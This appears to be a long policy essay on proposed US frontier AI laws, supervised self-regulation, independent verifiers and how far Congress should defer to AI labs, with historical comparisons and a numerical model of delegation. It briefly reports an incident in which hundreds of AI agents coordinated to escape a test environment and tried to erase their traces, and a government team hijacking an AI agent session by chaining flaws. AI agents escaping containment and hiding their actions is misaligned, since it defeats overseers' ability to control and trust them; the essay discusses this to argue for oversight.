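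The FRONTIER Act fixed some of the draft's faults. The draft used only revenue to decide which developers it covered, so a rich lab with no products could train a frontier model without having any duties under the bill. The new version applies basic duties to anyone above the computing threshold. It also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model, including one that a lab uses only internally, after finding in writing that a catastrophe is imminent. A catastrophe here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.

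The bill counts loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have required a report within three days, though it probably would not have justified a suspension. But the bill provides no money for the new office that would receive the report, gives that office no power to demand documents, and drops the draft's whistleblower protections. OpenAI endorsed the bill's third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

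The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is simpler and in one respect stricter, because a developer could not deploy a covered system without going through the government's program. The bill from Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, is the furthest from the labs' requests, because it would ban a kind of system that the other bills would allow under conditions. The ban depends on a list of "precursor" traits, which the magazine Reason argued in November would outlaw AI that people already use.

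Other efforts were narrower or less finished. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a House bill that would require AI companies to build a "kill switch" into their systems that a person could activate. The bill addresses loss of control directly, though a switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time and the model has not copied itself elsewhere. In the Senate, Thune and Klobuchar were still drafting text with Cruz. Thune and Klobuchar had sponsored a 2023 AI bill together that would have let companies certify their own compliance with federal standards for the riskiest uses, which may help explain the fear that the Senate talks would end in self-policing.

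House Democrats have already begun planning for the next Congress. Before they won the House, Lieu privately proposed to party leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they took control. In November, Casar said a priority for the new term was a ban on recursive self-improvement, which is narrower than his bill with Sanders. Bills that have not become law will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

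### Why outside critics don't want the labs to judge themselves

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma and the president of ARI, starts his argument for a law with what investigators learned about the OpenAI accident. From May to July, a series of incidents escalated until hundreds of AI agents were working together to escape their test environment. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board and tried to erase the traces of what they had done. Carson (2026) argues in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that the most dangerous models are the ones companies are still training and testing, which the public never sees.

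He wants three things from Congress. Labs would have to report serious incidents, including those in internal testing, and keep the logs. Independent auditors, working with government examiners, would have guaranteed, continuing access to the labs. Binding standards would govern high-risk internal tests and the use of AI in the labs' own research. The accident shows why auditors need guaranteed access. The nonprofit research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated it and published a report, but OpenAI decided whether and when to let them in and what they could examine. A lab that expected an embarrassing result could presumably have refused.

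Carson criticizes the labs, but in February 2026 one of them, Anthropic, announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a political group he helped to found. His support for a law therefore can't be counted as wholly independent of the company's. The gift doesn't make his argument wrong, and some of ARI's conditions for a law are tougher than Anthropic's.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* bases the same position on the principle that labs should inform the rules, because they have deep technical expertise, but people who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". Under its plan, the government would have the final say over standards and penalties, and at first it would also do the independent checking. ARI objected that neither the state laws nor any federal proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate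 for the risks. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which meets California's law with a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms.

Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, distrusts the labs more. He believes Amodei is sincere but complains that sincerity "takes a back seat" to commercial ambition. Amodei was worried enough to write the September essay but not enough to delay selling shares to the public. On this account, the labs' good intentions are real, but no one can rely on them because a lab can revise any proposal that gets in its way.

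Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, and that the supervisors have influence because of the threat of large fines. He also asks who would pay an evaluator at Anthropic. He argues that an evaluator paid by the company or its backers wouldn't be independent, and that one earning a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn would eventually apply for a job at the company. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

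Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. In September Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and by November he wanted outsiders to be able to block a model. A legal mandate would answer the objection about force, but Congress would still have to settle in the statute who pays, perhaps by charging the labs a fee and letting an agency hire the evaluators. Karpf also favors using existing laws, and cites the view of Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could be much more aggressive toward the industry.

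### What the public thinks

Most Americans appear to share the critics' doubts. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,001 voters whether they trusted technology executives to regulate the AI industry themselves, and 82 percent said they did not. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for stricter rules, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

The Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy, surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024. It found that 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Fifty-eight percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in the spring of 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed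 more slowly, and 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules.

These results mostly help the case for a law. But in the same Pew survey, 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, slightly more than the share who doubted the companies. People seem to want rules without expecting Washington to write good ones, and Johnson could fairly cite their low expectations. All three polls also predate the accidents of 2026 and the labs' own request for a law, either of which may have changed people's minds.

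### Do the labs want rules that keep rivals out?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics accuse the labs of a version in which large companies ask for costly rules because they can afford them and their smaller rivals can't. OpenAI faced this charge in August, when it asked California to add requirements to SB 53. Fortune (2026) noted that the request went against the usual assumption that companies want fewer regulations, and reported the suspicion that OpenAI was building a "regulatory moat". Karpf similarly says that Anthropic has consistently favored regulation that gives it an advantage over the rest of the industry.

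The suspicion has good precedents. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder for a small brand to take customers from a famous one. But a rule can be worth having even if it favors the company that asks for it. Public health groups supported the same law for reasons that had nothing to do with Philip Morris's market share.

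The labs reply that they would confine the rules to themselves. Lehane says a federal law should exempt startups and avoid "entrenching incumbents", and OpenAI would also exempt most open models, since few of them compete at the frontier. Amodei's principles are similarly narrow in scope. He says Anthropic has argued for regulation even when people accused it of seeking regulatory capture, and has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission.

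A narrow scope answers most of the charge, but an exemption for startups doesn't help a company trying to become the sixth frontier lab. It would face the full set of duties just as it became a serious competitor to the other five. How much this matters depends on what the duties require. A safety framework and a yearly audit are probably minor expenses for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. Continuous outside assessment, or a wait for an understaffed agency, could hurt more.

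The charge is most plausible for duties that the leading labs already perform, which include nearly everything on OpenAI's list, and least plausible for Amodei's speed limit. Under that limit, a company that has just trained the most capable model would have to wait before using it to build the next one, while rivals with older models caught up. Anthropic would give up part of its lead unless the limit also stopped those rivals from passing it.

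OpenAI's conduct in the states gives critics further evidence. The Next Web observed that the company had said nothing about a Florida proposal for criminal sanctions, which could suspend an AI company from operating in the state. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backs Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules. Although the money is his and not the company's, a legislator could reasonably conclude that OpenAI wants a particular kind of regulation and should not write the rules.

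Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the labs' request. In the post where he called AI fears a hoax, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule can't both ruin the labs and secure their monopoly, so a critic has to say which rule is at issue and what it would cost. The worry that self-interested companies will shape the rules applies more strongly to voluntary commitments, which the labs write, interpret and enforce themselves, than to legislation, because Congress can at least hear from the labs' competitors before it votes.

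## The middle position: private standards under government supervision

Under supervised self-regulation, AI labs write safety standards and a government agency has the final say. The labs know their models better than anyone else does, but they would also gain from writing their own rules, so this arrangement is meant to use their knowledge without relying on their good faith. Tillis's plan for companies to draft rules that Congress later codifies partly follows this approach, but he hasn't said who would supervise the companies.

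*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that an industry body write binding rules under a federal agency. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would check the labs, an idea the bill takes from the Great American AI Act. *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (Liccardo, 2026) proposes rewarding the safest labs with protection from state law.

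| | Industry body (Thomas) | Licensed IVOs (FRONTIER Act) | Referee (Liccardo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | A board of labs and independent directors | Congress sets a general test, and each IVO proposes methods for applying it | CAISI, based on the safest labs' practices |
| Who checks | The industry body or outside auditors | An IVO that the lab chooses | CAISI |
| Who punishes | The industry body, with fines, suspensions and bans | Courts, in cases brought by federal or state attorneys general | No one directly, but a lab that falls short stays exposed to state law |
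| Who pays | The labs, through fees | The lab pays its IVO | Presumably taxpayers, through CAISI's budget |
| Who can overrule | A new federal agency, then the courts | The Commerce Department, then the courts | Liccardo names no one above CAISI |

### A FINRA for AI

Thomas, a Harvard law student, bases his model on stock market regulation. A brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities, so FINRA can put a firm out of business by expelling it. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. That budget is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. The SEC sets the requirements for FINRA's board, and most board members must currently come from outside the industry.

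FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC can reject them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects firms and punishes violations. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

To copy this for AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join one industry body. Thomas would build that body out of the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association that includes every major lab except xAI. Each lab would have a seat on the board, as would independent directors approved by the agency, and labs would lend researchers to the committees that write the audit rules.

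Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The lab would have to run further tests before releasing it and, if the results were inadequate, add safeguards or hold the model back. If the lab released it anyway, the industry body could suspend the model and fine the lab. If the body did nothing, the agency could go to court itself.

This design answers two of the arguments for leaving the labs alone. Johnson feared that a statute would soon be out of date, but under Thomas's plan the technical rules could change without a vote in Congress. Sacks told the labs to agree among themselves, which could break antitrust law. A statute could make such an agreement legal and bind every lab to the same terms.

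The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private body, which is why Thomas gives the agency the final say over rules and penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A court might also block an AI body from suspending a model without government review, and suspensions are where speed would matter most. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas has written a paper on whether a FINRA for AI could survive a constitutional challenge (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

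The idea gained powerful supporters over the summer. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the leading labs to fund the body but independent experts and the open-source community to sit on its board. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the body would answer to the SEC. Lawfare reported that the plan had reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, for review. Fortune explained that Congress has expressly allowed only one federal agency, the SEC, to hand powers to self-regulatory bodies, though biological weapons tests are far from the SEC's usual work.

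In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Anthropic's participation is a little surprising because Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from its first day.

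### Licensed checkers

Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would license IVOs, and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The IVO would check whether the lab followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough, but it would not write rules for the whole industry. CAISI would get $100 million a year through 2029 and could also charge fees to IVOs and labs. The sponsors prefer private checkers because they consider them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026).

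The FRONTIER Act would move the licensing to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. It would require an IVO only for companies that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Congress would require a lab's precautions to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods for judging whether labs meet this standard, and Commerce would approve them before granting a license.

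Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this flexibility one of the bill's main strengths, because methods can improve without a new law. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which private regulators compete to meet goals set by the government. But the test is loose enough that a lab could argue that a very useful model justifies a considerable risk of catastrophe. Two competent IVOs might disagree about whether it does, and the lab chooses which one to hire.

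Once hired, the IVO has a right to see the lab's records and systems and to talk to its staff. It reports at least every six months to Commerce and the lab at the same time, which makes it harder for the lab to get the findings softened before Commerce sees them. The lab has 14 days to explain how it will address any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the lab's response is enough. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

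A lab that withholds records or lies in its response could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. The bill has no specific fine for ignoring an IVO's advice. The pressure to follow that advice would come mostly from publicity, since the lab must publish a redacted copy of each report, and from the Secretary's emergency power to suspend a model. The fine for disobeying a suspension rises to $10 million a day.

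King points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion on research and still avoid having to hire an IVO because it had no product to sell. The duty to hire an IVO also begins only a year after Commerce first licenses one that has room for a client, so if Commerce never licenses any, the duty never begins. ARI's plan would avoid this problem because the government would do the checking at first. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry.

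Thomas makes a different objection, that plans of this kind duplicate work, since the government must develop and run its own tests to know whether a private checker's results are valid. He is probably right, but the duplication might be worth the expense, because if Commerce can't repeat an IVO's tests, it has to take the results on trust.

### A referee in place of a regulator

Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat in the House, doubts that anyone can write good safety rules yet. Developers can't fully explain or predict what their models will do, so a model may pass every required test and still be dangerous. He would have CAISI find out which labs handle a given risk best and make their practices the standard. For example, a lab that met the standard for cybersecurity would get a safe harbor from liability under state law for that kind of risk. As the best labs improved, CAISI would raise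 the standard.

Liccardo hopes this would start a "race to the top", because a safer lab would gain a legal advantage over its rivals. The idea is attractive and requires less foresight from Congress than a detailed statute, but it still depends on reliable tests. Tests too weak to show whether a model is safe may also be too weak to show which of five models is safest. The best practice in an industry can also be inadequate. If every lab were bad at preventing loss of control, the least bad would still earn the safe harbor, and none would have much reason to improve unless it expected a rival to do so.

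Safety advocates object most to the reward for labs that comply, which is protection from liability. ARI says compliance with a federal program should not create immunity or even a presumption against liability. Under Liccardo's plan, the victims of an accident might lose their state-law claims because the lab had been as careful as its competitors.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The best evidence that companies can police one another comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down despite federal regulation. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the electric companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

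INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team that includes engineers from other companies. It grades the plant and reports to the owner's chief executive. At a yearly meeting, executives learn how their plants compare with others. INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, and it keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly. It has some financial leverage because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums.

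The companies also share the cost of a disaster. Thomas notes that private insurers cover only $500 million per plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the next layer of coverage comes from the reactor owners, not from government insurance as he describes it. Each owner must contribute after a serious accident at any plant, so a careless company threatens the other owners' finances as well as its own. The title of the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes this mutual dependence.

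American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after INPO began its work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its own rules after the accident, so nobody knows exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO also seems to have needed the NRC's authority. It criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that peer pressure worked partly because the companies knew the NRC could step in.

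Even together, INPO and the NRC could fail. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. INPO's inspections had not caught the damage, and the NRC had let the plant postpone a safety inspection. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

The comparison with AI is weakest on competition. Most electric companies in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by teaching another company how to run a reactor safely. An AI lab that shares its methods may help a rival catch up.

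### Boeing and the FAA

The FAA, Amodei's preferred model, delegates much of its work to industry. It must certify every new type of aircraft, and federal law lets it appoint the manufacturer's employees to do much of this on its behalf. In 2009 Boeing began running a unit for this work, staffed by employees whom Boeing chose and paid.

Boeing was under pressure to match a new Airbus when it developed the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

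An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but the people certifying the aircraft did not get a full account of the change. The panel also found that the FAA office in charge had about 45 staff to oversee a Boeing unit of about 1,500.

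In September 2020, the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient" FAA oversight. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known of problems and not reported them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected.

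The FAA had the legal power to refuse certification throughout its review of the 737 MAX. A statute that gives an agency the final say over AI standards could fail in the same way if the agency learned about models only from the labs. Congress drew a similar lesson in December 2020. It let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees, but required the agency to approve each of those employees, made it illegal to interfere with their work, and required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS.

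Delegation worked better in nuclear power than at Boeing because the private inspectors didn't work for the plant's owner, and the companies had a direct financial stake in each other's safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also had its own inspectors at every site and could close a reactor. At Boeing, the people who did the checks depended on the company for their careers, and the FAA relied on it for information.

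IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's unit, since they would be separate organizations whose licenses could be revoked. Thomas's industry body looks more like INPO with legal powers, but without the shared insurance. Either could come to resemble the Boeing arrangement if an IVO relied on one lab for most of its income, or if a supervising agency relied on researchers on loan from the labs to explain the tests. A model can also change much faster than an aircraft, so approval of last month's version may be weak evidence that this month's is safe.

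### Lenient checkers

Many critics on the safety side worry most about who pays the evaluators. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares lab-funded evaluation to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to grade mortgage investments, and many investments with top grades collapsed. King expects competition to reward careful IVOs, because no lab wants a checker with a reputation for incompetence. The banks had the same reason to want competent agencies, but they also wanted high grades for their investments.

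The FRONTIER Act contains some protection against this. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had found the problem and the lab had failed to fix it. This gives IVOs a strong reason to document the problems they find. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether IVOs were independent. But the bill makes IVOs almost immune from lawsuits. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so an IVO would not be liable for carelessness.

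Money can influence the standard as well as the inspection. The Council on Foreign Relations would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for defining what "safe" means. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, adds that independent verification needs records made as events happen. If nobody kept logs, an auditor who arrives after an accident can't do much.

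FINRA's history supports some of these worries. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers, whom FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police, avoided certain price quotes, which kept their profits high. The SEC responded by requiring more public members on the boards of such bodies. FINRA and the SEC also both missed Bernie Madoff's fraud, and FINRA set up a whistleblower office after it was discovered. Thomas argues that an AI body could learn from these failures and that a dozen labs are easier to watch than 3,000 brokers. But with so few members, each would have more influence over the body. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a self-regulatory body as one part of a system but not as a substitute for public oversight.

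### Standards that turn into licenses

People who want less regulation have the opposite worry, that a private standards body for AI would sooner or later become an arm of the government. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, recounts how Congress gave the SEC more power in 1975 to change self-regulatory bodies' rules and review their decisions, after gaps appeared in those bodies' work. The SEC also put informal pressure on them.

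Hassabis wrote that once the testing had been shown to work, models would be "required to pass it to be deployed in the US market", as SiliconANGLE quotes him. That requirement would effectively be a license. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Thomas doubts that compliance costs would keep anyone out of the market, since frontier models already cost billions of dollars, but a rule that rivals wrote to suit their own methods still might.

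The FRONTIER Act stops short of licensing models. The larger developers would have to register every year and pay a fee, but they could release a model without an IVO's approval unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order. The trade association NetChoice objected to the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and the risk to trade secrets, Roll Call (2026) reported.

The government already intervenes in model releases, which weakens this objection. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after private negotiations. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. The FRONTIER Act would limit that control by making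 the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way for anyone in the government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. The president would keep some control because he can dismiss the Secretary, but a provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and a lab could challenge a final one in court.

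## Does the labs' greater knowledge justify deference?

Johnson was right that Congress knows less about frontier AI than the labs do. Congress also knows less about medicine than drug companies do and less about flight than aircraft makers do, yet it regulates both industries. How much deference the labs deserve depends on whether Congress can narrow this gap and on how far the labs' interests differ from the public's.

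### What Congress knows about AI

A few members of Congress understand the technology well. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI from UCLA, and Lieu has a computer science degree from Stanford. The two led the 2024 House task force, which Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up. Its 24 members, half from each party, wrote a report of more than 250 pages with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. It advised Congress to regulate AI in small steps, through agencies that already knew each industry. Its chapters covered subjects from privacy to agriculture, but none was about losing control of a model.

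The Senate group had two Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In the fall of 2023 they held nine closed forums at which lab executives, academics and labor leaders briefed senators. In May 2024 they recommended spending $32 billion a year on civilian AI research and left most of the lawmaking to committees. Johnson later called much of both groups' work obsolete, but the senators' advice to give NIST more money to test AI is still sound.

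Congress once had its own technical office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to study new technologies for committees of both houses. OTA's board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. By 1995 the office had about 140 staff and a budget of about $22 million, and had published roughly 750 reports. That year a new Republican majority stopped funding it. Critics said its studies took too long, and some Republicans thought it was biased against them. The same majority cut the House's committee staff by a third. So part of the ignorance Johnson describes was Congress's own choice. Congress never repealed OTA's statute and could reopen the office by funding it.

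The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, took over some of OTA's work. In 2019 it formed a science and technology team of about 50 people and doubled its size within a few years. GAO has about 3,500 staff in total and a budget of about $812 million, most of which goes to other audits. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting that budget almost in half, but Congress kept it level. GAO can demand records from federal agencies but has no general right to a private company's records, so it can't inspect a lab.

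CAISI comes closer to what a regulator would need, because it tests models under voluntary agreements with the labs. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks AI agents, they could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but it had missed them despite knowing its product far better than the government did.

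Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, a tenth of what the Great American AI Act would have authorized each year. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI's technical work so that the center can supply test methods to government and industry, but he would not make it a regulator.

The FRONTIER Act contains the kind of mistake Johnson worries about. The bill lets Commerce raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. King objects that the threshold may need to go down as algorithms improve. He would also have the bill cover any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous abilities, however little computing power its training took. But King, who works at a think tank rather than a frontier lab, was able to notice the error, and Congress can fix it by changing a few words.

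### When deferring to an expert pays

Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied how someone in charge should control an agent who knows more but wants something different. Bengt Holmström, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on contracts, proposed letting the agent decide, within limits.

In 1987 Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel used similar reasoning to explain why the House often votes on a committee's bill without allowing amendments. Members will work hard to master a subject only if their colleagues won't rewrite the result, so the House accepts a somewhat biased bill because it is better informed. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), argued that Congress weighs the political drawbacks of writing detailed laws itself against those of handing decisions to an agency. It delegates more when a subject is technically uncertain,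 and less when the other party holds the White House.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the right strictness for a safety rule lies between 0 and 100, and every value is equally likely. The lab knows the right value and Congress doesn't. Precautions take time and money, so the lab would prefer a rule *b* points less strict than the right one. Congress's loss is the square of the error, so an error of 20 points is four times as bad as an error of 10.

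If Congress must set the rule without knowing the right level, its best choice is 50, and its expected loss is 100²/12, or about 833. If it defers, the lab always sets the rule *b* points too low, and the loss is *b*², which is 100 when *b* is 10 and 1,600 when *b* is 40. Deference therefore gives a lower expected loss only when *b* is under about 29.

Congress could also ask for the lab's advice and then decide for itself, roughly as it does at a hearing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 why this often works poorly. The lab has a reason to understate how strict the rule should be, and Congress knows it. When *b* is 10, the most the lab can credibly tell Congress is whether the right value is above or below 70. Congress then chooses 85 or 35, and its expected loss is 308. When *b* is 40, Congress can't believe anything the lab tells it, and its expected loss is again 833. This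 is a good argument for deference when the lab wants nearly what Congress wants, because the lab then puts its knowledge to better use by deciding than by testifying.

The remaining option is a floor, where Congress sets a minimum and lets the lab choose anything stricter. The best floor in this example is *b*. If the right value is above 2*b*, the floor makes no difference, and the lab sets the rule *b* points too low as before. If the right value is below 2*b*, the floor holds the rule at *b*, which is never more than *b* points from the right value. The expected loss is *b*² − *b*³/75.

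| Arrangement | Expected loss when *b* is 10 | Expected loss when *b* is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress sets 50 blind | 833 | 833 |
| Congress hears the lab's advice, then decides | 308 | 833 |
| The lab decides | 100 | 1,600 |
| Congress sets a floor of *b*, and the lab decides above it | 87 | 747 |

The figures for deference assume that the lab can go below zero, for instance by dropping precautions it already takes. If it can't, they fall slightly, to 93 and 1,173, but the floor is still better in both columns.

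Congress doesn't need to get the floor exactly right. When *b* is 10, any floor under 20 has a lower expected loss than leaving everything to the lab. A floor of 40 would be a mistake, with an expected loss of 267, because it would often force the lab to take unnecessary precautions. Johnson's fear of a moratorium also makes sense in this model. A total ban amounts to choosing 100 without knowing the right value, and its expected loss of 3,333 is about twice that of deferring to even the more biased lab. Supporters of a ban would reply that not every value is equally likely, and that the right one is close to 100.

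The example also shows that Congress has less reason to defer when it has more technical capacity of its own. Suppose its experts could narrow the right value to a range of 50 points. A rule in the middle of that range would have an expected loss of 208, a quarter of the earlier figure, and deference would do better only if *b* were under about 14.

The example simplifies in four ways. It assumes the lab knows the right answer, but the labs admit they can't fully predict their own models. If the lab's judgment typically missed by 20 points in either direction, deferring to it when *b* is 10 would produce a loss of 500, not 100. The example also treats a rule that is too strict as just as bad as one that is too lax by the same amount. If laxness could lead to an irreversible disaster, the best floor would be higher. It includes only one lab, while pressure from rivals may increase *b*. Finally,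 it assumes Congress wants the right answer. A legislature that wanted to punish an unpopular company or please a donor would have its own bias, which would make deference more attractive.

Nobody can measure *b* for an actual lab. It probably isn't zero, since Amodei proposed a legal wait of at least 60 days but gave his own company 14 days. The example does show that Congress doesn't have to choose between writing every detail itself and leaving everything to the labs. A duty to test models before release, or to report accidents, works much like a floor.

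### Experts with a stake in the answer

Knowledge enables a lab to set good standards but doesn't make it want to, so ARI would let the labs advise on the rules but not write them.

Commercial interests can also influence what experts find out. In 1924 several workers died after exposure to the lead compound that oil companies were starting to add to gasoline. A committee appointed by the surgeon general found no good grounds for a ban and called for more research, which the government left largely to the industry. For about four decades, most of the major research on leaded gasoline came from an industry-funded laboratory. Its director, Robert Kehoe, knew as much about the subject as anyone alive, and he maintained that ordinary exposure was natural and harmless. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had come to the question while trying to date the Earth, estimated that Americans carried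 about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

A supporter of the labs-first position can answer that AI labs have better motives than the lead industry had. Lead harmed people slowly, and they rarely knew the cause, but a lab that caused a disaster would probably be found out and ruined. More than a thousand lab employees signed a public warning about their own work, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Officials have interests too, and the government's private dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI over model releases don't suggest that Washington is a neutral judge.

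This answer is fairly persuasive for sudden accidents that investigators could trace to one company. It is less persuasive for risks that a lab could run for years without visible harm, such as relying on a monitoring system that usually works.

### How much risk to accept

Some decisions about safety aren't technical. The FAA requires any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which it interprets as about a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of flight. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets that figure, but they can't determine through engineering alone that one in a billion is acceptable and one in a million isn't. That depends on how much people value cheap travel and how much they fear crashes.

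A lab's staff may be the best people to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, but they have no special authority to accept that risk for everyone else. They would also receive an unusually large share of the profits if all went well. The AI Futures Project gives the example of capping the risk at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would have about an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If five companies did so independently, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe within the year would be about 45 percent.

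Supporters of the labs-first position reply that nobody can yet measure such a probability, so a limit in a statute would only look precise. Congress rarely sets such numbers, and the figure of one in a billion came from aviation regulators and engineers. They are right about the statute, but a lab that releases a model has also judged how much risk is acceptable, whether or not it states a number, and if Congress does nothing, that judgment stays with the company.

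### Leaving the details to an agency

Drug regulation shows how a government can control an industry that knows more than it does. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied for US approval to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and knew much less about the drug than the company did. The law gave her 60 days to object. She kept returning the application as incomplete and asking for better evidence that the drug was safe. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application a few months later.

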